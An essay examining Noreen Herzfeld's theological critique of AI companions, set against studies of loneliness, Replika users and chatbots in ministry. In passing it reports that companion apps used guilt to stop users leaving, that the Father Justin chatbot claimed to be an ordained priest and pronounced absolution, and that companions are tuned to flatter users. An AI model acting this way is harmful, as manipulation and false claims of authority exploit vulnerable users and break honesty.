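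## AI chatbots as companions: loneliness, substitution and simulated care

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Herzfeld's verdict on such chatbots has changed little since early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. That February, *AI fails to fill the role of 'man's best friend'* (Fritz, 2023) quoted her as saying that AI "can't care about you, or anything" and was "pretty sociopathic". In a lecture abstract from the same year, in *Theology Day 2023*, Herzfeld (2023) described ChatGPT as a program that can act as a collaborator or "relational partner", and asked whether Christians were now extending their call to be in relationship to include computers. In her Upper House lecture on 11 March 2026, she also spoke at length about the companies that sell AI companions,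 and her main example was a woman who fell in love with an AI companion.

### Rosanna Ramos and Eren

Rosanna Ramos, a jewellery maker from the Bronx, created Eren Kartal on Replika, an app whose users design a companion and can pay to make it a romantic partner. Herzfeld and The Cut's 2023 report *The Man of Your Dreams* both describe him as six foot three and from Ankara, with sky-blue eyes and a liking for baking and mysteries. Herzfeld called him Ramos's husband, and the South China Morning Post's *Woman who 'married' an AI chatbot after toxic relationships* dates the wedding to March 2023. Herzfeld did not mention that Ramos also had two children and a long-distance boyfriend, so Eren had not replaced everyone in her life. She also left out the sexual and physical abuse Ramos suffered growing up, which helps to explain why Ramos wanted a partner she could control.

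Herzfeld judged Eren by Barth's four criteria, one of which is looking the other in the eye. Ramos can look into the eyes of his avatar, she said, but nobody is physically there. Eren fails this criterion more clearly on Herzfeld's older reading of it, which asks for openness on both sides. Ramos likes him because he is "a blank slate", which means he has nothing to disclose.

Herzfeld allowed that people do speak with chatbots, with the reservation that they don't know who else is listening. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that no conversation took place, since two friends on a tapped telephone still hear each other. Her better objection, made earlier in the lecture, was that language models learn from language about the world and not from the world itself. Longmore (2023), in *AI do*, describes Ramos sitting in Central Park and telling Eren that the birds kept coming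 to her. He replied that it seemed peaceful and that he loved birds. If Herzfeld is right about language models, Eren gave this fitting reply without knowing what a bird is.

Herzfeld granted that a chatbot can give aid through words, but "he ain't gonna bring you chicken soup when you got the flu". A friend in Australia couldn't bring soup either, yet Herzfeld counts that friend's help. An AI agent could order the soup, although she told The UpWords Podcast that she would never give one her credit card. Barth's demand that aid go both ways is harder for Eren to meet, because he needs nothing from Ramos. Ramos says that he asks for feedback and that giving it makes her feel she is "finally getting my voice". The feeling may well have done her good, but on Herzfeld's account the feedback benefits the company, not Eren, because the company uses conversations to improve its product.

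### Whether gladness needs a body

Herzfeld argued that an AI cannot meet the last criterion, doing something gladly, because that requires acting freely and feeling glad. An AI isn't free, because it has to respond as its makers programmed it to. To show that it can't feel, she used the psychologist Jerome Kagan's division of an emotion into four stages. A person perceives something, her body changes, her brain interprets both together, and she settles on a response. A chatbot can take in a message, analyse it and respond, but it has no body to change, so it only mimics emotion. Herzfeld compared this to sociopaths, who lack the bodily feeling of empathy but are good at working out what a caring person would say. She said a relationship with an AI will probably feel like one with a sociopath, "charming at first, but empty in the long run".

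Herzfeld called an AI "always coerced". Taken literally, this is wrong for the same reason as her talk of sex slaves, but she is right that an AI lacks ordinary freedom. In February 2023 Replika began censoring sexual conversations, and companions that had readily taken part in them started to respond coldly. One user called his an "empty shell". The companions now refused because the company had decided they should. A determinist might object that genes and upbringing programme people too, so Herzfeld's premise depends on a view of free will that she didn't defend in the lecture.

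Her claim about the body is harder to assess. A woman paralysed from the neck down feels very little below her injury but can still be terrified or delighted. This suggests that emotion can survive the loss of much bodily sensation. It doesn't refute Kagan, since the woman's brain still receives signals from her face, and from her heart and gut through nerves that bypass the spinal cord.

A robot could have something like the missing stage. Suppose a sudden shout made its motors heat up, its sensors detected the heat, and its software took the heat into account before choosing what to do. The robot would go through all four stages, but few people would conclude that it was frightened. Kagan's stages don't include what Herzfeld most needs, which is that the bodily change is consciously felt. Her argument excludes chatbots, but to exclude robots like this one, she has to rely on her view that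 a full encounter requires consciousness.

The same difficulty would arise if researchers found an emotion-like state inside a language model, such as one that appeared whenever a user described a bereavement and made the model's replies gentler. "Mimicry" would be too simple a description, because the state would be shaping what the model did, but it wouldn't follow that the model felt sorry. Herzfeld could call the state one more piece of analysis, while someone who thinks feeling is a kind of information processing could call it the feeling itself. We can't use Kagan's stages to decide between these views, because the stages presuppose a body.

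Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano hold that emotions are wholly relational and don't belong to individuals, according to the review of *Living with Robots* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If so, a robot that responded well to people might take part in emotion without any private feeling. The reviewer objects that someone far from other people can still be terrified by a flood or delighted by a shiny rock. That seems right, and it supports Herzfeld's assumption that gladness must be felt by someone.

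Her comparison of chatbots with sociopaths gives little support to the claim about bodies, since sociopaths have them. Sociopaths also have aims of their own, which account for much of the danger they pose, while Herzfeld holds that chatbots have none. But the comparison does imply that users will eventually find their companions empty. Herzfeld saw a "creeping disillusionment" among her students. Zhang and colleagues surveyed users of Character.AI, a site for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 331 were still using chatbots and 108 had stopped. A woman with a Replika told The Cut that she could see herself talking to him at 80. So some people do tire of their companions, but most do not find them empty within a year.

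### Agreeable companions

Herzfeld's newer objections concern business. Companies make their chatbots agreeable because a user whose companion annoys him can switch to a competitor's. She borrowed Pope Leo's phrase "love for sale", which was almost literally true of Replika in 2023, when it charged $69.99 a year for voice calls, $300 for a companion for life and $20 for an engagement ring. Muldoon and Parke make a secular version of the complaint in *Cruel companionship* (2025), arguing that the apps exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity.

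Competition doesn't always produce agreeable companions, however. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye. The chatbots made users feel guilty for leaving or hinted at what they would miss, and these tactics kept people talking for longer. The companies want attention, and flattery is only one way to get it. This makes Herzfeld's suspicion of their motives more reasonable, but her picture of companions that tell users what they want to hear is too simple.

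She also warned that companies record what people tell a chatbot. A friend can repeat a secret, but at least one knows which friend heard it. Her most alarming example, which she didn't name, was a South Korean service for grieving widows run by scammers who waited for the widows' credit card numbers. Mozilla's *Replika* (2024) put a privacy warning on Eren's app. This privacy objection is a serious one for the products now on sale, but it wouldn't apply to a companion that ran entirely on its owner's computer.

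Her third complaint is that a chatbot mirrors its user. Following Sherry Turkle, she called this narcissism, by which Turkle means a weak sense of self that needs constant validation rather than an inflated one. Ramos agrees that chatbots mirror their users, but she likes this. "They're reflecting your persona back to you," she said. The reflection isn't always flattering, however. Margaret Skorupski, a New Yorker in her 60s, vented her anger on her Replika as if writing in a journal, and the chatbot grew so violent in their role-play that she eventually "killed" it.

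Herzfeld also repeats her objection to sex robots, that nobody grows through love tailored to them. She told The UpWords Podcast about a boyfriend who loved baseball, which bored her until he took her to games and she learned something about it. A companion designed to suit her would have shared her lack of interest. Yet one user in The Cut's report, a 52-year-old woman recently diagnosed with autism, took up dance classes, the violin and hiking because she had a chatbot to share them with. Herzfeld's claim that such love will "never cause us to grow" is therefore too strong. Another user, Denise Valenciano, left her boyfriend within two months of downloading Replika and declared herself "happily retired from human relationships". The reporter had expected companions to isolate people but concluded that they more often prepared users for the world. However, she was talking to people who had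 stayed with their chatbots, who are unlikely to be typical.

### Loneliness and time with other people

Surveys and trials can test whether a chatbot makes its users less lonely and whether they see less of other people, but they can't settle whether the chatbot is ever glad. Herzfeld introduced the subject by saying that socialising has fallen by about 30% among American men and 45% among teenagers, figures she credited to the Pew Research Center without giving dates. The figures may explain why Mark Zuckerberg expects people to want AI friends, but they can't show that chatbots caused any of the decline.

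The first experiments found benefits from AI companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reported a week-long study in which participants' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before they talked to the chatbot and about 7.6 points lower afterwards. The journal version, published in 2026, reported that the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. These scores come from just before and just after a conversation, so they mainly show temporary relief.

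Longer experiments have been less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI friend called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a drop of around 9%. Chatting with Sam improved students' moods more than journaling did, but had no more effect on their loneliness.

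Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that the chatbot fell short because it didn't give students the chance to offer support themselves, though the trial didn't test this explanation directly. Li is a psychologist with no stake in Barth's theology, but the explanation matches his criterion that aid be mutual.

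A much larger trial in France found harm. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that researchers asked half of 12,365 adults to hold personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they were lonelier than the others, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups, the trial is the best evidence so far for Herzfeld's fear about substitution. But it doesn't show that the harm came from talking to a machine in particular. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggests that an AI conversation may prolong brooding, and a month of writing about one's troubles in a diary might do the same. The Canadian trial did compare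 chatbot use with keeping a diary, and the chatbot users did no worse.

Longer studies of people's ordinary chatbot use find a similar pattern but can't establish its cause. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more loneliness, measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but not the reverse.

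Zhang and colleagues looked directly at whether chatbots replace time with people. Character.AI users who engaged more with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The differences were small. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use were about a sixth of a standard deviation below average in time with people. The researchers asked about that time only in the second survey, so they can't say whether it had fallen. People who already had little company may have talked to chatbots more. Also, 63% of the original 1,182 participants didn't complete the second survey, although the researchers adjusted their results for this.

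*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gives some reason not to exaggerate the danger of dependence. It assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion every day for three weeks or to play word games. In the month after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming. But people assigned to a chatbot may be less likely to get attached than people who seek one out. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* concerns people who chose to use one. In interviews, 18 users said they had often turned to a companion when they were grieving or lonely, or after a relationship ended. Replika users' posts on Reddit also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups.

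Herzfeld's claim that AI companions won't cure loneliness has held up well. There is less evidence that they make it worse, and that evidence depends heavily on the French trial.

### People who have nobody else

The psychologist Paul Bloom (2025) defends AI companions without claiming that they care about anyone. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, he doubts that AI is conscious and calls ChatGPT a glorified auto-complete, but says he found it calming to talk to at three in the morning. Roughly half of Americans over 60 say they are lonely, depending on how one asks, and he argues that there isn't enough money or labour to give each of them a sympathetic listener every day. He writes that refusing to explore AI as an alternative can seem "almost cruel". He also cites a study in which health professionals compared answers to medical questions without knowing who had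 written them. They rated ChatGPT's answers empathic about ten times as often as doctors'.

Bloom shares Herzfeld's worry about most people. He thinks loneliness is a signal, like hunger, that pushes us to call a friend or to ask what we are doing to drive people away. A companion that always acts fascinated by its user turns the signal off. This is close to her argument about growth, without the theology. They differ over people who can't act on the signal, such as someone with dementia whose friends have all died. Herzfeld hopes that disillusioned users will decide to "get out and meet real people", which doesn't help a person who can't. Bloom wouldn't mind that such a person's companion fails Barth's criteria, since he asks only that it comfort her. To answer him, Herzfeld would have to show that the comfort does harm, perhaps because relatives visit less when they know she has a companion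 to talk to.

The evidence about such people is poor. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the Canadian trial, points out that students have plenty of chances to meet others and that companions might do more for isolated older people. Osmonbekov mentions a New York programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but describes no comparison group. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions, though they may have turned to chatbots because they were already unhappy. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) reports a survey of 277 users in which lonelier people felt closer to their companions if they tended to avoid intimacy, and less close if they were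 secure in their relationships. An average across all users may therefore hide opposite effects. A fairer test of Bloom's proposal would give some housebound people a companion and others a daily call from a volunteer, and would measure both their loneliness and how many visitors they had.

### Confession, counselling and prayer

Herzfeld sees few good uses for AI in ministry. She told The UpWords Podcast that church exists so that people can be together, and that they learn to live as Christians partly by watching others. She thinks chatbots can be dangerous in counselling because they tell people what they want to hear, unlike the prophets, who told Israel what it needed to hear. She also wants prayers and sermons to come from someone's heart.

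At Upper House, Herzfeld told the cautionary tale of Father Justin, a chatbot that Catholic Answers created to answer questions about the faith. People began confessing to it, she said, until the Vatican stepped in. *Spiritual Conversation with a Companion Machine* (Watts and Wilks, 2024) doesn't mention the Vatican in its account, but adds that the chatbot claimed to have been ordained in Rome and pronounced absolution. Within two days of its launch, it was presented as a layman instead of a priest.

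Watts and Wilks are nevertheless hopeful about spiritual conversation with machines, and they answer Herzfeld's complaint about mirrors. In nondirective counselling, the counsellor's main task is to reflect back what the client has said so that the client can explore it, which Joseph Weizenbaum's simple program ELIZA imitated in the 1960s. A machine that reflects people's words back can therefore help them examine themselves, provided that it doesn't also tell them they are right. Watts and Wilks think a machine could also lead someone through a structured practice such as the Ignatian Examen, a prayer that reviews the day.

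Watts and Wilks offer only slight evidence, from two small studies. In one, six churchgoers talked to what they thought was a computer, though a person was typing the replies. They rated the benefit at 4.8 out of 10, and most said they could accept such a system as a priest or confessor. In the other, 13 people rated conversations with a real language model. They found it more humanlike but rated the benefit at only 3.0, and one called the experience shallow. Watts and Wilks don't expect machines to replace spiritual advisers, whose empathy, wisdom and bodily presence they value much as Herzfeld does. They count confidentiality among a machine's advantages but concede that manufacturers may make it hard to achieve. Herzfeld's warning about recorded conversations applies directly to this claim.

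Herzfeld explains the desire for such partners theologically. She quoted Augustine's line that our hearts are restless until they rest in God, and said that a society with less faith looks elsewhere for a non-human companion and ends up building one. If she is right, one would expect believers to be less drawn to AI companions than other people are. A survey could check that, though no experiment could show that a lonely Replika user is longing for God.

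Herzfeld has advised newcomers not to use AI at all. She told The UpWords Podcast that her main reason was ecological, because the programs use so much electricity. That objection applies to any use of a chatbot, not just companionship. At Upper House she was less strict. She respected a colleague who refuses to use AI, but she thought AI was almost unavoidable and asked people to limit their use.

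Watts and Wilks describe Xian'er, a robot at Longquan monastery in China that can chat about Buddhism at a simple level but sometimes tells people to go and ask one of the monks. Xian'er comes closer to what both they and Herzfeld could accept. A company that makes money from its users' attention has little reason to build a chatbot that refers them to other people.
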